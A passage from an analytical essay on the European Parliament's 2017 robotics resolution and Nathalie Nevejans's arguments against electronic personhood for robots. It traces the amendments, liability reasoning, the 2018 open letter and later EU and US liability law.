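The changes were not systematic. According to the European Parliament's list of amendments, Max Andersson proposed "quasi-independent". Angel Dzhambazki proposed a new recital about machines with "the capacity to think and make decisions independently". The adopted recital G replaced "think" with "be trained" but kept "independently".

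The European Parliament kept "smart robot", the term Nevejans most wanted to remove. Delvaux's annex had distanced itself somewhat from the word "smart" by putting it in quotation marks throughout, but the Parliament kept the marks in only one heading.

The added criterion about life also achieves little. It excludes almost no machines, except perhaps those built from living tissue, and it leaves open whether a robot could be conscious, the possibility that troubled Nevejans. The definition in the annex omits this criterion.

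Paragraph 3 is closer to her concerns. It highlights the serious emotional or physical impact that attachment to robots could have, particularly on children, the elderly and people with disabilities. There is no good evidence that she was responsible for it. The resolution cites a different study, on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, and other MEPs had the same worry. In November 2016 the Civil Liberties Committee approved an opinion warning of "harmful dependence on robots" by 47 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The European Parliament published the opinion with the committee report. The opinion's rapporteur, Michał Boni, raised emotional dependency again in the plenary debate (European Parliament, 2017).

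Nevejans thought the draft's point that humanity must keep control of its creations was worth repeating. But Axel Voss proposed cutting the passage about control and the survival of the species, and the adopted recital P states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Paragraph 3, however, states that it is essential for humans to have control over "intelligent machines" at all times.

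## How far science fiction explains the electronic personhood proposal

Nevejans blamed science fiction for the electronic personhood clause as well as the Asimov recital. She wrote that people who want legal personality for robots have a "fanciful vision of the robot" that comes from novels and films. Her legal argument against the status is much better than this accusation.

### From agents to persons

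Delvaux arrived at electronic personhood through the recitals on liability, and none of them mentions Asimov or any other fiction. In the European Parliament's draft, she reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Robots can learn from experience and take independent decisions, so they increasingly resemble agents (recital Q).
2. The more autonomous they are, the less they are simple tools of a maker, owner or user. The ordinary liability rules are therefore insufficient, and new ones should focus on how a machine can be responsible, "partly or entirely", for what it does (recital S).
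3. It is then unclear whether robots are natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they need a new category with its own rights and duties (recital T).
4. The Commission should therefore explore, among other options, making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots electronic persons (paragraph 31(f)).

Recitals U to Z add a practical worry about liability. Existing rules work when a victim can trace a robot's act to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience may do harm that nobody could have foreseen, and Delvaux thought these rules would then not determine who must pay.

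The second step is weak. A dog is more than a simple tool, and its owner cannot foresee everything it will do, but French law still makes an animal's owner or user pay for the damage it causes, even if it has escaped. Delvaux listed animals in recital T without considering this solution. This omission is an ordinary gap in an argument, and science fiction is not needed to explain it.

Personhood also had a small place in Delvaux's plan. The annex to the draft provides for strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but not for electronic persons. Nevejans also preferred insurance, so she and Delvaux agreed on the main remedy.

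### A person with or without a human behind it

Nevejans started from the reasons for giving legal personality to non-humans. Delvaux did not claim that robots are conscious, as campaigners claim animals are, which left the comparison with companies. Nevejans cited Thomas Hobbes, who traced the word "person" to the Latin for a mask, and she called a company without humans a "mere empty shell".

She then argued that if there is a human behind the electronic person, that human is the real actor and the status is an elaborate fiction with a pointless result. If there is no human, the robot itself must act in law, which she considered impossible, now and probably for a long time, for "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will". She thought Delvaux leaned towards a robot with no human behind it, because paragraph 31(f) covers machines that deal with third parties independently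 and recital S makes the machine responsible.

Having humans behind a robot does not by itself make electronic personhood pointless. Companies have humans behind them too, and they are useful because they keep a business's money apart from its shareholders' money. In slides for a July 2017 talk, Nevejans (2017) quoted the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, as rejecting the comparison with companies because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This is true of a company's decisions but not of its debts, since shareholders in a limited company normally lose only what they put in.

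An electronic person could likewise own a fund that stayed with the robot after a sale. Nevejans therefore needed to show that the status would offer nothing beyond insurance. She didn't do this in detail, but a hypothetical case shows it fairly well. Suppose a delivery robot starts a fire that does €500,000 of damage to a shop, and the robot has €200,000 in its own name. If its status shields the maker and the owner, the shopkeeper loses €300,000. If it doesn't, the maker, the owner or their insurers pay the rest, and compulsory insurance could have covered the full amount without making the robot a person.

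Charles Corval, a doctoral researcher in political theory, had a similar doubt. In *Les revendications de droits pour les robots* (2023), he wrote that he was sceptical of some of the legal constructions proposed for robots because they overlap so much with existing ones.

The other half of the dilemma rests on the assumption that a legal actor needs a will. Paying damages does not seem to require one, since a bank can release money from a fund when a court orders it. But somebody has to instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle a claim or fight it. A workable electronic person would therefore need a human representative, at least for the robots Nevejans was discussing, and the status would then be justified only if it were useful. Her dilemma still holds in this form, although it depends less on the robot's lack of consciousness than she thought.

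### Leave for a farm robot

Nevejans also argued that legal personality would bring rights with it, and she asked whether these would include rights not to be destroyed, to dignity, to equality with humans, to retirement and to pay. A robot in a hostile environment might refuse to cross a dangerous zone, a farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. She wrote that nobody would buy such machines and that it would be simpler to keep employing people.

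The examples prove little about a limited status, because a legislature chooses which rights a legal person has. Companies, for example, can own property and sue but have no right to annual leave. The salary example has some basis in the draft, because paragraph 31(b) mentions payments to robots for their services. But Delvaux wanted that money to go into the compensation fund for victims rather than to the robot as wages.

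*Le robot personne* (2018), a French legal article, presents a more careful version of Nevejans's worry. It argues that the law tends to create what it declares, so once robots have legal personality, people will say that they are persons and draw further analogies. Its examples are claims to moderate wear, careful maintenance and a reasonable working life, though it admits that this still sounds like legal science fiction. Delvaux had made such analogies easier to draw by writing of "specific rights" without specifying them.

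### Where supporters got the idea

Nevejans named no supporter who had taken the idea from fiction. A page before making the charge, she conceded that the draft did not base personality on consciousness and that the status would serve "a simple operational objective", which was to make robots liable. Someone who saw robots as humanity's alter ego would be unlikely to defend the proposal on those grounds.

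Delvaux's remarks do not suggest that she confused robots with the humanlike machines of science fiction. In the European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), an interview first published that January, she described a limited electronic personality, at least for cases where somebody needs compensation, on the same principle as for companies. She said that creating this status would take time and that the urgent need was a framework for robots on the market now or within a decade. She also said that a robot is not a human being and never will be, and that it can display empathy but does not feel it, which is consistent with Nevejans's own view.

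Other supporters also compared robots to companies. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, quoted the Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti, who wanted robots to have a personality "like companies have" and said this did not make a robot self-conscious or able to marry. Delcker traced this kind of legal personhood to Pope Innocent IV, who gave it to monasteries in the 13th century, long before science fiction existed.

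The French lawyer Alain Bensoussan's position is harder to attribute to science fiction. He first argued for a robot status in January 2013, in a magazine column that his law firm, Lexing, reproduces. He wrote that giving robots all human rights, including voting and privacy, made no sense at present. He doubted that a robot could be criminally responsible, since that requires discernment. He suggested a status like that of companies, which he called a pure legal construction designed for practical needs. One of the pictures beside the column comes from the film *Robot & Frank*, but he argues on legal grounds.

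Bensoussan's later writing gives Nevejans more support. In *Le droit naturel base de la personne robot ?* (Planète Robots, 2018), he proposed natural law, the idea that some rights follow from a being's nature, as a basis for the robot person. A caption there suggests that a robot's freedom might lie in deciding "en ses algorithmes et conscience". This plays on a French idiom for judging by one's soul and conscience, so it may not mean that robots are conscious. In a 2020 interview, *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être* (Planète Robots), he still wanted each robot to have an identification number, capital and a legal representative. But he also expected AI to come closer to human intelligence, wanted the law to protect robots from mistreatment, referred to a new "robohumanité", and said that people always come back to Asimov's laws. Nevejans's description fits these later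 views quite well, but the interview came four years after her study.

Alain Bensoussan's influence on the draft is uncertain. Corval interviewed eight roboticists and theorists of robotics, and several thought that his work with his co-author Jérémy Bensoussan had influenced Delvaux's proposal. A researcher whom Aimar interviewed for a French political review said the same, adding that Alain Bensoussan's argument was for protecting victims through a legal fiction and did not depend on robots being conscious. These are outsiders' impressions, and none of them shows how Delvaux drafted the clause.

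Electronic personhood could be a good idea even if every supporter got it from a film. Likewise, Nevejans's point that Asimov wrote his Laws for stories does not show that the Laws are bad. An idea's origin matters when people use fiction as evidence for a factual claim. Delvaux's recitals do contain a factual claim, that learning robots will cause harm for which nobody would have to pay under existing law. Nevejans tested this elsewhere in her study by taking likely accidents and asking who would pay, and in each case she found a person or firm to answer for the damage. Those findings are a stronger argument against electronic personhood than anything she wrote about novels.

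Other opponents have argued against electronic personhood without blaming science fiction for it. *Should android (robots) be given legal personality?*, another French study, rejects arguments from usefulness, from robots' growing freedom of decision and from the interests of humanity. It concludes that the only rational test is whether a machine has become self-aware. Nevejans also accepted that people would owe a conscious machine basic rights. Both works reject a legal status like a company's but leave open a future claim based on self-awareness or consciousness.

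### What changed in the adopted text

The personhood clause passed the February 2017 vote, but in a weaker form, and MEPs rewrote several of the clauses before it.

| Subject | Draft report | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the status (31(f), later 59(f)) | None given | "in the long run" |
| Content of the status (31(f), later 59(f)) | "specific rights and obligations", including making good damage | Responsibility for making good damage |
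| Robots that act independently (31(f), later 59(f)) | "applying electronic personality" | "possibly applying electronic personality" |
| Aim of new liability rules (recital S, later AB) | How a machine can be responsible | Clarity on the liability of "various actors" |
| Legal category of robots (recital T, later AC) | Mentions "rights and duties" | No mention of rights or duties |
| Compensation fund (31(b), later 59(b)) | Could receive payments made to robots | No mention of payments to robots |
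| Whose liability it is (paragraph 26, later 52) | "robots' liability" | "civil liability for the damage caused by robots" |

Nevejans wanted to ban the phrase "robots' liability" because it implies that the robot might be liable. The European Parliament removed it from the numbered paragraphs but left "the liability of robots and of artificial intelligence" in the annex. MEPs also added to paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. This is in some tension with paragraph 59(f), though the words "in the long run" more or less reconcile the two.

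These changes go in the direction she recommended, but that does not show that she caused them. Members were already submitting amendments in the month she finished her manuscript, and the resolution does not cite her study. Anyone who read the draft as a legal text might have objected to undefined rights for machines.

Without the "specific rights", her examples of leave and salaries are much weaker objections to electronic personhood. Her argument about usefulness still applies in full, because an electronic person whose only function is to pay for damage does the same job as an insurance policy.

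### The 2018 open letter

Nevejans continued her campaign after the vote. In a message in *AI and Robotics* inviting colleagues to sign an open letter, Nevejans (2018) wrote that she had drafted it "on the model of Elon Musk's" because the Commission was preparing its first communication on AI and might include legal personality for robots. She described the resolution as proposing that status, but it only requested a study of it. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), written by a signatory, dates the letter to March 2018.

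More than 100 people had signed when she sent the message. Delcker counted 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April, and RENFORCE Blog reported that 257 people had signed by 8 June. The signatories included computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and company heads.

The letter's wording on fiction is more careful than her study's. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, the signatories objected that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots can do and understood only superficially how they learn. They also described its perception of robots as "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".

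The part about press announcements fits Bensoussan better than the part about fiction. In *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (Planète Robots, 2018), his reply to the letter, he supported his case with a machine that paints a Rembrandt, a program that beats a Go champion, and IBM's Watson, which he said detected 90% of tongue cancers where specialists found 50%. He cited no medical study for the figure. The best-known announcement of the period, that Saudi Arabia had made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen, cannot explain the resolution because it came in October 2017, eight months after the vote.

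The signatories also restated the dilemma in terms of legal models. If a robot's legal status followed the model of a natural person, the robot would have human rights. Daily Sabah's *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) reports that the letter's examples included the rights to remuneration and citizenship. The signatories thought this would conflict with the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. They also rejected the company model because, in the words UP' Magazine quotes, it "implies the existence of natural persons behind it".

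Delvaux and Bensoussan both wanted something like the company model, so the objection about human rights does not apply to their proposals. The objection about companies depends on a robot having nobody behind it, but Bensoussan proposed giving robots a legal representative, and Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it.

Nevejans gave Delcker a better reason, that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed, called the Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility. Whether manufacturers would escape it depends on whether the robot would pay instead of them or as well as them, which paragraph 59(f) leaves open. If the robot paid instead, manufacturers would have less reason to build safe robots. Bensoussan denied that the status would excuse manufacturers.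 Sharkey also suspected their motives, but Corval found it difficult to establish that the industry was using the idea for its own ends.

Some of the signatories' doubts were unrelated to how people imagined robots. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to create such a legal person. The seminar persuaded the RENFORCE Blog post's author to sign. That post opens by comparing the robots in *Bicentennial Man* and *Ex Machina*, so thinking about films does not indicate support for personhood.

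Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that the experts had read only part of her report, that some of them had contributed to the work behind it, and that the Parliament had merely asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She said she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. Her account of the clause is correct, since personhood was one option among six in the draft and in the final text. But when a parliament lists an idea as a possible solution, it gives the idea some standing, and it was reasonable to argue against it before the Commission replied. Delvaux told Delcker that her main aim had been to start a public debate, which might conclude that electronic personality "is not a good idea".

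### Later law

The Parliament reached that conclusion in October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for artificial intelligence with Axel Voss as rapporteur. MEPs stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, which was the worry in Delvaux's recitals, the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

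EU legislation has since placed liability only on human beings and companies. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. Injured people can claim against manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to help victims prove fault, did not include electronic persons either. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

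Some American legislators want to rule the status out altogether. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and make people and companies responsible for the harm AI causes. Nevejans had argued against the status in 2016 on the grounds that machines lack consciousness and that a human must answer for them, though Ohio's legislators could easily have arrived at both reasons without her.
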